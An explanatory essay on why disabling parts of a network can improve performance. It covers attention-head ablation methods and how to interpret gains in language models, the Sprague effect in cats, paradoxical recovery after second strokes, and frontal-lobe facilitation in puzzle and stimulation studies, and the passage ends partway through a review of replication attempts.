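# When removing part of a network improves its behavior, and what that says about internal suppression

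## What is removed, and what counts as an improvement

An ablation is an experiment in which a researcher disables one part of a neural network and measures how the rest performs. The equivalent in a brain is a lesion, which may come from a stroke or a wound rather than an experiment. Performance usually gets worse, but occasionally it improves, which is known as lesion facilitation. Sometimes it improves because the missing part had been suppressing something useful, but several quite different arrangements inside a network would produce the same improvement, and a higher score alone is not enough to distinguish them.

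In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) studied SmolLM3, a small open language model with 576 units called attention heads across its 36 layers. They disabled each head in turn on 2,000 arithmetic problems, kept the ten most promising candidates, and tried disabling those in groups of up to three. They chose the best group before testing it on 1,000 new problems. Disabling that group raised accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5% without retraining. They found gains in all twelve combinations of three models and four tasks, though nine were under three points. They say they do not know what the removed heads had been doing.

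### From tokens to logits

SmolLM3 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a starting vector of numbers, called its embedding. A sequence of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of simple units that processes each position separately.

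Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and their account of it comes down to two lines:

final vector = embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

logit of token t = final vector · readout vector of t

The dot in the second line is a dot product, and the logit is the raw score of token t as the next token. A function called softmax turns the logits of the whole vocabulary into probabilities. (A rescaling step before the readout complicates the arithmetic a little without changing the picture.)

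Because the total is a sum, each part's direct contribution either raises or lowers a token's logit. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up these contributions in eighteen models and found that the push away from the predicted token is a median of seven times the net push toward it. Oskin attributes this opposing push to upkeep, the work of carrying the stream from layer to layer and keeping it organized, rather than to widespread suppression. Elhage and colleagues had already seen hints of units that read information and write out its negative, perhaps only to free up space. A negative contribution is therefore weak evidence of suppression. A suppressor, in the sense used here, must respond to a particular signal by reducing that signal or its effect on the output.

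Researchers can also inspect a model's predictions before they are finished, with little extra computation. The model normally applies the readout once, after the last layer, but researchers can apply it at an intermediate layer too. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) did this to GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* and called the method the logit lens. Early layers tend to give nonsense or shallow guesses, which later layers refine. After the words "model with 175", for example, an intermediate layer favors "million", and the last layers settle on a comma. (The right answer was "billion".) The lens picks up only what already looks like a prediction about tokens, and the stream holds other information too. In work on suppression, the lens can reveal a token that is a strong candidate midway and a weak one at the end. Ablation can then test whether some part pushed the token down.

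### Ways of removing a part

Later layers will read a vector from the ablated part whatever the researcher does, so the researcher has to choose what that vector is. Zero ablation puts in zeros. Mean ablation puts in the part's average output over some reference set of inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) has a helpful way of writing the difference. Split a head's output on input x into its average and its variation around that average:

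output(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation removes δ(x) and leaves μ alone.

The value that replaces a component's output can change the result a great deal. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which a head adds the same value, such as 100, to the residual stream on every input. The head carries no information about the input, but zeroing it could severely damage the model's performance because the later layers were trained with the extra 100 present. Mean ablation would have no effect, since the head's mean output is also 100.

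Gains are open to the same confusion. Nguyen and colleagues zeroed heads in SmolLM3, so the model may have improved because it lost a constant offset that happened to hurt arithmetic, rather than because it lost a response to the problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, with no reason to treat it as a component's resting state. Resample ablation instead uses the component's output on a different input. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson study in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), uses the constant that harms the model least.

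The choice between zero and mean ablation often barely matters. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) ablated the five heads most important for grade-school word problems in Llama-3.1-8B. Performance fell by 40.6% when they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros and by 36.3% when they used means, a difference well within the variation between runs. But researchers cannot know in advance whether the choice will matter, and in *Thinking Sparks!* the mean-ablation variants often failed to separate groups of heads that the researchers wanted to compare.

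Directional ablation has a different target. Instead of a component, it removes one direction in the residual stream. Let h be the stream's vector at some position and r̂ a vector of length one pointing in the chosen direction. The dot product h·r̂ measures how far h extends along r̂, and the ablated vector is

h′ = h − (h·r̂)r̂

If h is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). Any number of heads and MLPs may have written along r̂, and the operation deletes all of those contributions while leaving the part of their output at right angles to r̂ unchanged. It is still a kind of zero ablation, confined to one coordinate. If that coordinate averages 5 on ordinary text, setting it to 0 moves the activation away from its average.

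Sometimes the experimenter has not removed the part named in the write-up. A projection matrix mixes the outputs of a layer's heads before they join the stream, so a head's output has to be zeroed before the mixing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a slice after the mixing, which removes part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. On GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads, the effects from this code had a correlation of 0.057 with the effects from a corrected version, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

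### Loss and release

Neurologists encountered damage that adds behavior long before there were models to ablate. John Hughlings Jackson, one of the founders of clinical neurology, gave the classic treatment, notably in *The Croonian Lectures on Evolution and Dissolution of the Nervous System* (*British Medical Journal*, 1884). Wiest (2012), in *Neural and Mental Hierarchies*, summarizes his idea that higher centers of the nervous system inhibit lower ones. A lesion in a higher center therefore causes both negative symptoms, which are losses such as a paralyzed limb, and positive symptoms, which are activity that the lower centers produce once they are no longer inhibited.

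Newborns close their hands on whatever touches the palm, and this grasp reflex fades as the frontal cortex matures. It can return in adults with extensive frontal damage. Dead tissue cannot produce the reflex, so intact tissue must be producing it, which suggests that the frontal cortex had been suppressing that tissue. Wiest also describes utilization behavior, in which patients with frontal lesions pick up and use objects placed before them even after the examiner asks them to stop.

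"Positive" here means only that something has been added. Most released behavior doesn't help the patient, and it would count as facilitation only on a test that happened to reward it. Jackson's scheme also assumes that higher centers control lower ones. A transformer's layers have an order, but the order alone doesn't show that one layer controls another, so a claim of release in a language model needs its own evidence.

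### Five readings of a gain

Suppose performance rises after a removal and the experimenter ablated what they meant to. At least five things might have happened.

1. The ablation removed a suppressor. The part responded to a signal and pushed it down, and on this test the signal was useful.
2. The ablation removed a competitor for the same output. The part promoted an answer of its own, without responding to the right one, and the right one now wins more often.
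3. The ablation removed a part that is useful elsewhere. Its work helps on other inputs or other tasks and gets in the way on this one.
4. The gain is noise, or a chance result of the search. The part may have added only random variation to the output, or the experimenter may have tried so many removals that one of them looked good by luck.
5. The ablation shifted a criterion. The network now gives "yes" on more or less evidence than before, which suits the test better, though it separates the cases no better than it did.

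A popular guess is that removing components can help because they compete with each other. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing a small number of heads raised accuracy on some prediction tasks, while zeroing a few hundred destroyed it. The paper attributes this to a "resource race" between competing circuits, but states this only as a belief. Accuracy would rise and collapse in much the same way if the heads were useful elsewhere.

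Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated that last possibility mathematically, using a toy attention model with three heads trained on two tasks that share an input U. The correct answer to task A ignores U, while the correct answer to task B is a·U plus another term. The model has to use a single weight on U for both tasks, and the best compromise is a/2, which leaves each task with a squared error of a²/4. They proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, concentrates each input in one head when it starts from small random weights, and that with probability 4/9 the head carrying U carries neither of the other inputs. In that case, deleting the head reduces the error on task A to zero and quadruples the error on task B to a². Training had not failed, because the compromise was the best joint solution, and the head was not suppressing anything. It is unknown whether SmolLM3's heads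 work this way, and we can't tell from the rise in an arithmetic score.

Some reported improvements may be luck, a possibility that usually gets too little attention. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removed heads one at a time from four layers of several models, scored every version on the same 500 mathematics questions, and plotted the best head's score minus the baseline for each subject. Their headline result is a 16% rise in counting and probability. But they used the same questions to choose the best head and to measure its gain, and each subject covers only a fraction of the 500. The best of many noisy scores will usually beat the baseline even if no head matters. SmolLM3's arithmetic gain does not have this problem, because 131 extra correct answers on 1,000 fresh problems is far too many to be luck. The same model's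 gain on a programming test is only eight answers out of 500, or 1.6 points, which could easily be chance.

Shifting a detector's criterion can raise its accuracy without improving how well it separates targets from non-targets. Suppose a detector fires on 70% of targets and 5% of non-targets. With equal numbers of each, it is right 82.5% of the time. If a lower threshold makes it fire on 86% of targets but also on 14% of non-targets, it is right 86% of the time. Yet d′, the standard measure of separation, is about 2.2 in both cases. By contrast, *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) reports that removing interfering content improved separation, cutting the false-alarm rate from between 0.2 and 0.3 to about 0.1 while leaving the hit rate almost unchanged. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect.

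### One removal, two verdicts

Whether removing a part counts as an improvement depends on the test, even when the part is definitely a suppressor. A model with two parts shows this. It chooses between a word that has already appeared in the text and a new word whose logit is fixed at 0. A copying part adds 3 to the repeated word's logit, and a suppressor subtracts 1.5. (*Copy Suppression*, a 2023 paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, describes a real suppressor of this kind, a head in GPT-2 Small.) The measure is loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct word, so lower is better.

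Removing only the suppressor raises the repeated word's logit from 1.5 to 3 and its probability from 0.82 to 0.95.

| How often the repeated word is correct | Loss with suppressor | Loss without it | Accuracy in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.20 | 0.05 | 100% |
| Nine times in ten | 0.35 | 0.35 | 90% |
| Three times in four | 0.58 | 0.80 | 75% |

Removing the suppressor cuts the loss by three quarters on text where copying always works. On text where copying works three times in four, removal makes the model overconfident. The loss on each wrong copy rises from 1.70 to 3.05, which outweighs the reduced loss on the right ones. The ideal logit for that text is about 1.1, and the model was fairly close to it with the suppressor in place. Removal breaks even when copying works roughly 90% of the time.

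Accuracy doesn't capture any of this because the repeated word is the top choice in every row, with or without the suppressor. Huang makes the same criticism of accuracy in real ablations, where a model that gets 99.5% of answers right can lose a lot of confidence before any answer changes.

The result also depends on the replacement value. If every text in the reference set contains a repeated word, the suppressor's average output is −1.5, and mean ablation changes nothing. If half of them do, the average is −0.75, and the loss on the text where copying always works falls to 0.10 instead of 0.05.

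## A second brain lesion that restores sight in cats

In 1966 the neuroscientist James Sprague reported that cats blinded on one side by brain surgery could respond to things on that side again after a second operation, which destroyed more of the brain. Neurologists now call this the Sprague effect. Sprague concluded that the second lesion had removed a source of inhibition. Over about the next thirty years, experiments, several of them his own, supported his view that inhibition was involved but suggested that it came from a different part of the brain from the one he had removed.

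### The parts involved

Each half of the brain handles the opposite half of the visual field. In mammals, the main route for vision runs from the eyes through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the visual cortex at the back. People who lose the left visual cortex can't see anything to the right of where they are looking, a condition called hemianopia. Ro and Rafal (2006), in *Visual restoration in cortical blindness*, contrast this with neglect, in which patients fail to notice things on one side even though the brain still processes them, sometimes enough to identify their meaning.

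An older route runs from the eyes to the superior colliculi, a pair of small structures on the roof of the midbrain. In vertebrates other than mammals, all visual input takes this route. Each colliculus contains a map of the opposite half of the visual field. Its upper layers receive signals from the retina and the visual cortex, and most cells in its deeper layers are active when the animal plans or makes an eye or head movement toward something (Krauzlis, Lovejoy and Zénon, 2013, *Superior Colliculus and Visual Spatial Attention*). A bundle of nerve fibers called the commissure joins the two colliculi.

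The last part is the substantia nigra pars reticulata, or nigra for short. It lies lower in the midbrain, also in a left and right pair, and its cells inhibit the colliculi more or less continuously. When they pause, the colliculus can trigger an eye movement. Most of these cells act on the colliculus on their own side, but a few send fibers across the midline. In three monkeys, Yasuda and Hikosaka (*To Wait or Not to Wait*, 2017) identified 198 nigral cells that projected to the same-side colliculus and 16 that projected to the opposite one.

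### Sprague's experiment

Sprague (1966), in *Interaction of cortex and superior colliculus in mediation of visually guided behavior*, removed all the visual cortex on one side of a cat's brain. The result is the same for either side, so this section treats it as the left in this and the later experiments. The cat no longer responded to anything in the right half of its visual field. The standard explanation was that sight requires the visual cortex, so the loss had to be permanent.

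Sprague then removed the right colliculus, and the cat began turning toward objects on its right again. Cutting the commissure had the same effect.

This result is strange because the right colliculus maps the left half of the visual field. Sprague proposed that the left colliculus, which he had not touched, could still guide the cat toward things on its right. It had stopped doing so after the cortical surgery because the right colliculus was inhibiting it. Removing the right colliculus ended the inhibition, as did cutting the fibers that carried it.

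The improvement is relative to the cat after its first operation. Nobody claimed that a cat with two lesions sees better than an intact one, and gains relative to healthy people would be a different and more surprising finding. (Researchers have since tried two-step removals on language models as well.)

### Cells or passing fibers

Surgeons in these experiments removed the colliculus by suction, which takes out everything in the area, including fibers of passage, which run through the tissue but start and end elsewhere. Both of Sprague's successful operations had destroyed such fibers, so neither could show that the cells of the right colliculus were responsible.

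Wallace, Rosenquist and Sprague (1989), in *Recovery from cortical blindness mediated by destruction of nontectotectal fibers*, separated the two possibilities by cutting either the front or the rear half of the commissure. Nearly all the fibers connecting the two colliculi lie in the front half. If Sprague's original explanation was right, cutting the front half should restore orienting and cutting the rear half should not, but they found the reverse.

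They also injected the right colliculus with ibotenic acid, which kills nerve cells but largely spares fibers passing among them. The cats stayed blind on the right. When the researchers then cut the rear half of the commissure in the same animals, orienting returned. This second step shows that these cats could recover and that killing the collicular cells had not been enough.

Rosenquist, Ciaramitaro and colleagues (1996), in *Ibotenic acid lesions of the superior colliculus produce longer lasting deficits*, found a related pattern in cats with an intact visual cortex, where the more destructive of two operations did less lasting harm. Removing one colliculus by suction, along with the fibers passing through it, blinded four cats on the side opposite the lesion, but all recovered fully within four and a half weeks. Killing only the cells, in nine cats, caused blindness that lasted an average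 of 16.6 weeks, and might have lasted longer had the researchers not killed some animals and operated again on others. A collicular lesion alone produced a long deficit only if the fibers in the commissure were still there.

In any network, removing a part also interrupts signals that pass through it from elsewhere, so the effect may not come from losing the part itself. The faulty GPT-2 ablations that Huang found had a similar defect, because they disturbed every head in a layer at once.

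### Which fibers, and on which side

The rear half of the commissure carries fibers from many places. More than 40 groups of cells send input to a colliculus from the opposite side of the brain, and any of them might have been the source of the inhibition. Wallace, Rosenquist and Sprague (1990), in *Ibotenic acid lesions of the lateral substantia nigra restore visual orientation behavior*, narrowed these down with a tracer that travels backward along fibers to the cells they come from. They injected it into a colliculus of one normal cat and one cat with the rear of its commissure cut, then compared the labeled cells to see which groups sent fibers through the rear of the commissure.

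They then killed the candidate groups with ibotenic acid in cats that had already lost the visual cortex on the other side. Small lesions in one zone of the right nigra consistently restored orienting to the right. (The zone may also include a little of the tissue just above the nigra.) Lesions of the other candidates did not restore it, and neither did large lesions of the nigra, even though they included the same zone.

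By this point the explanation was that cells in the right nigra inhibit the left colliculus through crossed fibers, and that the cat recovers when those cells die. The left nigra also inhibits the left colliculus, through a much larger set of fibers, so destroying it should restore orienting too. Ciaramitaro and colleagues (1997), in *Ibotenic acid lesions of the substantia-nigra pars reticulata*, destroyed the left nigra in 23 cats and followed them for between 4 and 31 weeks, but none recovered.

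That failure cast doubt on the whole idea of disinhibition, so the next experiment tested it without relying on any particular source of inhibition. In *Disinhibition of the superior colliculus restores orienting to visual stimuli* (1997), researchers injected the left colliculus itself with bicuculline, which blocks receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. For several hours afterward, three of the eight cats oriented to objects on their right.

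Only three of the eight cats responded, and it is unclear why the other five didn't. The three successes are still informative, because a slow natural recovery would not come and go within a day, and the researchers ruled out effects of the injected volume and its acidity. In the first hour, the drug also caused approach and avoidance movements that the cats could not hold back. The researchers distinguished these from the later orienting, which matters because a cat with a new urge to turn right would score better on its right side without seeing anything there.

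For a cat with no left visual cortex, the results so far are as follows.

| Second intervention | Does orienting to the right return? |
|---|---|
| Right colliculus removed by suction | Yes |
| Cells of right colliculus killed, passing fibers spared | No |
| Front half of commissure cut | No |
| Rear half of commissure cut | Yes |
| Right nigra, small lesion in one zone | Yes |
| Right nigra, large lesion | No |
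| Left nigra destroyed | No (0 of 23 cats) |
| Inhibition blocked in left colliculus | In 3 of 8 cats, for hours |

Crossed inhibition from the right nigra explains most of this, but not the results for large lesions or the left nigra. The large lesions may have failed because they also killed the cells that inhibit the right colliculus. If the two colliculi compete to control where the cat turns, releasing both might give the left one no advantage. This doesn't explain the left nigra result, because the left nigra sends few fibers to the right colliculus. Perhaps the left colliculus depends on something the left nigra's cells do. Yasuda and Hikosaka found that many same-side cells in monkeys change their firing at particular moments, some pausing when a target appears and others firing more to delay a movement. Killing the cells would remove this timing along with the inhibition. But bicuculline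 should also interfere with the timing, and it still worked in three cats.

So the side of a lesion matters. Researchers destroyed two groups of cells of the same kind, both inhibiting the same target, and got opposite results. Knowing that a part inhibits something useful was not enough to predict the effect of removing it.

### Competition between the two sides

The 1989 experiment seemed to rule out the right colliculus as the source of the problem, and reviewers have often interpreted it that way. Krauzlis and colleagues attribute the effect to input from the nigra or from the pedunculopontine region, a nearby part of the brainstem, rather than to interactions between the colliculi. The 2024 review *Seeing without a Scene* attributes it specifically to the crossed nigral fibers, which it says relay signals from the frontal eye field, a cortical area that helps control voluntary eye movements.

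Cooling experiments complicate this. A cooled region stops working and starts again when it warms up, so each cat can serve as its own control. In *Restoration of visual orienting into a cortically blind hemifield by reversible deactivation*, Lomber, Payne and colleagues (2002) cooled a small area of the right parietal cortex in two cats without a left visual cortex. Orienting to the right became almost normal, while cooling neighboring areas had no effect. In a third cat, they cooled the upper layers of the right colliculus. This also restored orienting, which spread from the center of the visual field toward the edge as the temperature changed. The cooling did not affect how the cats responded to sounds, so they had not simply become more alert or more willing to turn.

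It isn't clear why the third cat's result differed from that of the cats that stayed blind after ibotenic acid. The cold may have reached the passing fibers, or suddenly and temporarily silencing the right colliculus may help in a way that permanent cell death does not, but one animal isn't enough to settle the question.

Rushmore, Valero-Cabré and colleagues (2006), in *Functional circuitry underlying visual neglect*, measured different brain regions' uptake of a glucose-like tracer, a marker of activity. After damage to the left visual cortex, or cooling of the left parietal cortex alone, uptake fell in parts of the left cortex and midbrain and rose in the deeper layers of the right colliculus. It did not change in the right cortex. In cats that recovered while the researchers cooled the right parietal cortex or right colliculus, uptake on the right side fell to normal or below. They conclude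 that the two halves of the brain suppress each other at the level of the colliculi. This evidence is correlational, and the increased activity in the right colliculus could result from the imbalance rather than maintain it. Valero-Cabré, Toba and colleagues (2019), in *Perturbation-driven paradoxical facilitation of visuo-spatial function*, still name Sprague's first idea, that one colliculus inhibits the other, as the most notable explanation.

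The evidence that competition occurs is stronger than the evidence for where it occurs. Rosenquist and colleagues blinded cats on the left by killing cells in the right colliculus. Some of these cats later lost their left visual cortex too, and they immediately went blind on the right and regained their sight on the left. The second lesion had only disabled the other side, without adding anything to the machinery for seeing on the left.

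### What came back

These experiments measured orienting. Typically, the cat looks straight ahead at a food reward, an object appears off to one side, and the experimenter records whether the cat turns or walks toward it. A cat can pass without recognizing the object, and the second operation doesn't replace the missing cortex. Ro and Rafal note that the colliculus can't effectively distinguish colors or the orientation of lines, and that in humans its pathway doesn't normally support conscious sight. Rushmore and colleagues accordingly describe their result as a reversal of the neglect component of the blindness. "Restored sight" fairly describes the cat's response to something moving on its right, but probably not its ability to interpret a picture.

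Detecting and locating things is still a real ability, and other work supports the idea that the colliculus can provide it. Monkeys that lose the primary visual cortex gradually regain the ability to detect spots of light in the affected part of the visual field over a month or two, without a second lesion. The review *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* reports that they are completely blind there if they also lose the matching part of the colliculus.

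### A remote effect of the first lesion

The left colliculus of Sprague's cats was intact but not working, because of damage elsewhere. The Swiss neurologist Constantin von Monakow named this kind of effect diaschisis in 1914. Carrera and Tononi (2014), in *Diaschisis*, define it as a change in activity that a local injury directly causes in distant brain areas. They add that it should correlate with behavior and tend to fade with time. The cats fit the last condition least well, since their blindness usually lasted until someone intervened.

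Diaschisis is easy to find on a brain scan but hard to connect to symptoms. For instance, damage to one side of the upper brain often lowers metabolism in the opposite half of the cerebellum, yet Carrera and Tononi report no definite effect on behavior. Cats with the Sprague effect are unusual because a second intervention tested the connection, and the behavior returned when the colliculus became active again.

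Later researchers describe the problem as one of balance. The colliculus receives excitation from the eyes and the cortex and inhibition from the other side of the brain. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the left colliculus gets 3 units of excitation from the eyes, 4 from the cortex and 4 units of inhibition, and can guide a turn whenever excitation exceeds inhibition.

- Intact cat: 3 + 4 − 4 = 3, so it turns.
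- Left visual cortex removed: 3 − 4 = −1, so it doesn't.
- Inhibition removed as well: 3, so it turns again.

The inhibition is the same in the first two lines. It was harmless, and maybe useful, while the cortex offset it. On this view, the suppression in a Sprague cat is real, but the inhibitory cells are not a defect, and we shouldn't expect removing them to benefit a healthy animal.

By the same arithmetic, strengthening the excitation and leaving the inhibition alone might also restore sight. Dakos, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia*, did roughly this with three cats that had been blind on the right for two and a half to three months. Every day the cats had 50 trials in which a light on the blind side came on together with a burst of noise from the same place. After seven weeks they responded to lights alone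 at every location tested on that side, with 89% to 95% accuracy, about the same as on the good side.

The researchers also showed the cats matching lights on the left and right at the same time. If the inhibition from the right were still dominant, the cats should have ignored the right-hand light. One cat chose the left light 61.5% of the time, but the other two preferred the right, one of them on 85.5% of trials. *Reversing Hemianopia by Multisensory Training Under Anesthesia* reports that this kind of training works even on anesthetized cats.

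So removing the inhibition is one way to restore orienting, but the blindness does not depend on inhibition alone. According to the anesthesia study, the colliculus loses its visual responses after the cortical lesion but still responds to sound and touch. This is another problem for the simple picture of balance, because uniform inhibition of the whole colliculus should weaken all three.

### Second strokes in people

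No one can repeat Sprague's experiment on people, but a few patients have had the two lesions by accident.

*Unilateral spatial neglect recovery after sequential strokes* (Vuilleumier et al., 1996) describes a patient whose severe left-sided neglect, caused by a stroke in the right parietal lobe, disappeared abruptly after a second stroke in the left frontal lobe. The second stroke's damage included the left frontal eye field, which fits the later proposal that the crossed fibers carry signals from there. But this second lesion was in the cortex, not the midbrain, and the patient had neglect rather than hemianopia.

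Weddell (2004), in *Subcortical modulation of spatial attention including evidence that the Sprague effect extends*, describes a case closer to the original anatomy. A man with a midbrain tumor developed neglect of his left side after damage to the right frontal lobe. Later he showed clear evidence of damage to his left colliculus and began orienting to both sides again. Then his right colliculus was probably damaged too, and he developed a lasting neglect of his right side. This last change is hard to explain by simple competition, because damage to the right colliculus should have helped his right side. Weddell's explanation requires an overcompensation in the thalamus.

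A more recent case doesn't follow the pattern. In *Spontaneous Paradoxical Improvement of Motor Function after a Second Stroke*, Li, Bloch and colleagues describe a 53-year-old woman whose left arm and leg had been paralyzed since a stroke two years earlier. She then had a new stroke in the middle of the old one. By the third day she could lift her upper arm and thigh against gravity, though she still couldn't move her hand and foot. The new damage was not in the opposite half of the brain, so there is no reason to think it released anything there. She had also been weak on her right side for a couple of days, which a stroke on the right side of the brain does not readily explain.

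These cases are weak evidence, even taken together. Most patients with neglect improve anyway, as Ro and Rafal point out, and many recover completely, so some will happen to get better around the time of a second stroke. Coincidence is less likely for Vuilleumier's patient, who changed suddenly, but a growing tumor affects a lot of tissue at once and its effects are hard to date. Doctors are also much more likely to write up a second stroke that helped than one that made things worse. Without knowing how many patients had similar second strokes and did not improve, we can't tell how often the effect occurs in people.

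A controlled trial that reduces activity on the undamaged side would be a better test. Researchers have tried this after strokes with magnetic pulses and weak electric currents applied through the scalp. Valero-Cabré and colleagues review these attempts and question whether theories of rivalry between the hemispheres lead to effective treatment.

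## People who do better after frontal damage or disruption

Sprague's cats regained an ability they had lost to an earlier injury. A few people with brain damage had no such earlier injury, yet they do better on certain tests than people with no damage. Some of the best-studied examples involve the frontal lobes. They come from patients solving puzzles and from healthy volunteers whose frontal cortex researchers disrupted for a few minutes with magnetic pulses.

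### Kapur's collection of paradoxes

The neuropsychologist Narinder Kapur made such improvements a subject of study in their own right with a 1996 review in *Brain*, calling them paradoxical functional facilitation. Neurologists normally work out what a brain area does from what patients can't do after losing it. In *Positive Clinical Neuroscience*, Kapur, Cole and colleagues (2013) argue that this approach leads researchers to overlook improvements.

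Kapur (2011), in *Paradoxical functional facilitation and recovery in neurological and psychiatric conditions*, sorts the effects into five groups:

- Lesion facilitation, in which patients outperform people with intact brains.
- Double-hit recovery, in which a second lesion relieves a problem that the first one caused, as in Sprague's cats.
- Hinder–help effects, in which something that helps healthy people hinders patients, or the other way round.
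- The lesion–load paradox, in which the size of the damage doesn't match the size of the deficit.
- Paradoxical positive outcomes, in which a deficit brings a longer-term benefit. Some studies find that people who remember little of a head injury are less likely to develop post-traumatic stress disorder, though others don't.

These groups are defined by outcome rather than mechanism, and lesion facilitation alone covers very different cases. Kapur and his co-authors mention a patient with object agnosia, an inability to recognize objects by sight, who was better than healthy people at finding faces hidden in a picture of a forest. They also mention people with amnesia who did better on a learning task in which associations from earlier trials had become misleading. Forgetting helped them on that task, which doesn't mean their memory had improved.

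As with the second strokes, doctors mostly write up the striking cases, so a collection like this can't show how common the effects are. Malhotra (2011), reviewing Kapur's book *The Paradoxical Brain* for the neurology journal ACNR, liked it but thought the paradoxes were sometimes forced when the biology was merely complicated.

### Matchstick arithmetic

The frontal example that researchers cite most often uses a puzzle. The experimenter lays out a false equation in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, and the participant has to make it true by moving one match. In the easiest problems, the solution changes a number. IV = III + III becomes VI = III + III, for example. The hardest problems, known as type C, look like this:

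III = III + III

The solution is to turn the plus sign into a second equals sign, giving III = III = III. Most people don't think of this because equations at school have only one equals sign and rarely have the same number on both sides. The psychologist Günther Knoblich and his colleagues had argued that solvers must relax such assumptions to see the answer. Separately, the neuroscientist Chris Frith had proposed that the lateral frontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, narrows possible responses to those that suit the task.

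Together, the two theories predict that people with damage to the lateral frontal cortex should find type C problems easier than healthy people do, because an intact lateral frontal cortex would narrow the search to a range that excludes the answer. Reverberi, Toraldo and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Better without (lateral) frontal cortex?* with 35 patients who each had a single area of brain damage, and 23 healthy people of similar ages. Among the patients with lateral frontal damage, 82% solved the type C problems, compared with 43% of the healthy participants.

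The difference is large, and the researchers had a reason to expect it, which makes it more convincing than a surprise explained afterward. But the samples were small. The 43% is ten of 23 participants, and the lateral frontal patients were only some of the 35. Three more successes among the healthy participants would have made the difference statistically insignificant.

These patients had not tried the puzzles before their injuries, so the study compares different people rather than the same people before and after. Kapur and colleagues also point out that a patient's behavior reflects how the rest of the brain has adapted to an injury, and intact areas may have taken on new functions by the time of the test. A patient may therefore solve a type C problem partly because of that reorganization and partly because a constraint is gone.

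If the lateral frontal cortex narrows the search for answers, damage to it should make most problems harder, because most answers lie where people normally look. Other reasoning tests fit this prediction. The press report *Brain damage study leads to new discovery* describes tests of verbal analogies and logic puzzles in which patients with right frontal lobe damage made about 15% more mistakes than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere.

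### Magnetic pulses and hidden patterns

Stimulation experiments avoid some of the problems of studying patients. Researchers can randomly assign healthy people to real or sham stimulation and test them within minutes, before the brain has had weeks to reorganize. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head produces magnetic pulses that induce small electric currents in the cortex underneath. One pulse per second for several minutes tends to make the motor cortex less excitable for a while afterward, so researchers usually call this slow rate inhibitory.

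The usual target is the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper part of the lateral frontal cortex, which supports planning and working memory. The usual measure is implicit statistical learning, which means picking up regularities without trying to or noticing. In one common test, a picture appears in one of four positions and the participant presses the matching key. Every second position follows a hidden pattern, and the ones between are random. If the pattern is 2, 4, 3, 1, the whole sequence is

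2 r 4 r 3 r 1 r

where r is any of the four positions. Two trials after position 2, then, position 4 is likely. Half of all trials belong to the pattern and always land on the likely position. The other half are random and land on it a quarter of the time, so 50% + 12.5% = 62.5% of trials are likely ones. With practice, people respond faster on these than on the rest, and the difference in reaction time is their learning score.

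In *When less is more*, Ambrus, Vékony and colleagues (2020) applied slow pulses to both sides of the prefrontal cortex at intervals while 16 people learned such a sequence. Another 16 people received sham stimulation. The researchers tested both groups during learning and then ten minutes, two hours and 24 hours later. The stimulated group's advantage in learning the pattern emerged only at the 24-hour test.

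An overlapping team then tested whether stimulation could help people use a pattern they had already learned. *Enhancing retrieval capacity of the predictive brain through dorsolateral prefrontal cortex intervention* (Szücs-Bencze, Vékony and colleagues, 2025) was a preregistered study of 101 people. On the first day, everyone practiced the sequence for 2,000 trials, and the groups learned about equally well. On the second day, they received ten minutes of slow pulses on the left, the right or both sides, or a sham treatment with the coil turned away from the head, and then did another 400 trials.

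The group that received pulses on both sides had higher learning scores than the sham group (t = 3.04). With 25 people in each group, the difference was about 0.86 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. The group that received pulses on the left side also did better than sham, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The right-sided group showed no clear gain.

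The researchers had predicted that stimulating both sides would work best, because with one-sided stimulation the unstimulated side might make up for the stimulated one. But they also describe all three stimulated groups' scores as similar. A significant result in one group but not in another doesn't show that the two groups differ.

The stimulated participants were not noticeably faster at the task as a whole. The difference in speed between likely and unlikely trials was larger, which means their responses depended more on the pattern. That is better statistical learning, but participants could also raise their score by slowing down on unlikely trials, which would not make them better at pressing keys.

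### Failed replications and missing ones

Prutean, Martín-Arévalo and colleagues (2021) searched the literature for *The causal role of DLPFC top-down control on the acquisition* and found seven studies that stimulated the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC) with magnetic pulses or weak electric currents and measured implicit sequence learning. Two reported better learning, one by Ambrus and colleagues and the other by a team that included several of the same people. At least four found no effect.

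One of those four, *No effects of transcranial DLPFC stimulation on implicit task sequence learning* (Savic, Cazzoli and colleagues, 2017), used both electrical currents and magnetic pulses. The magnetic experiment was larger than the study by Ambrus and colleagues, with 32 people in the stimulated groups and 16 in the sham group, but its participants had to learn a hidden order of tasks rather than of positions.

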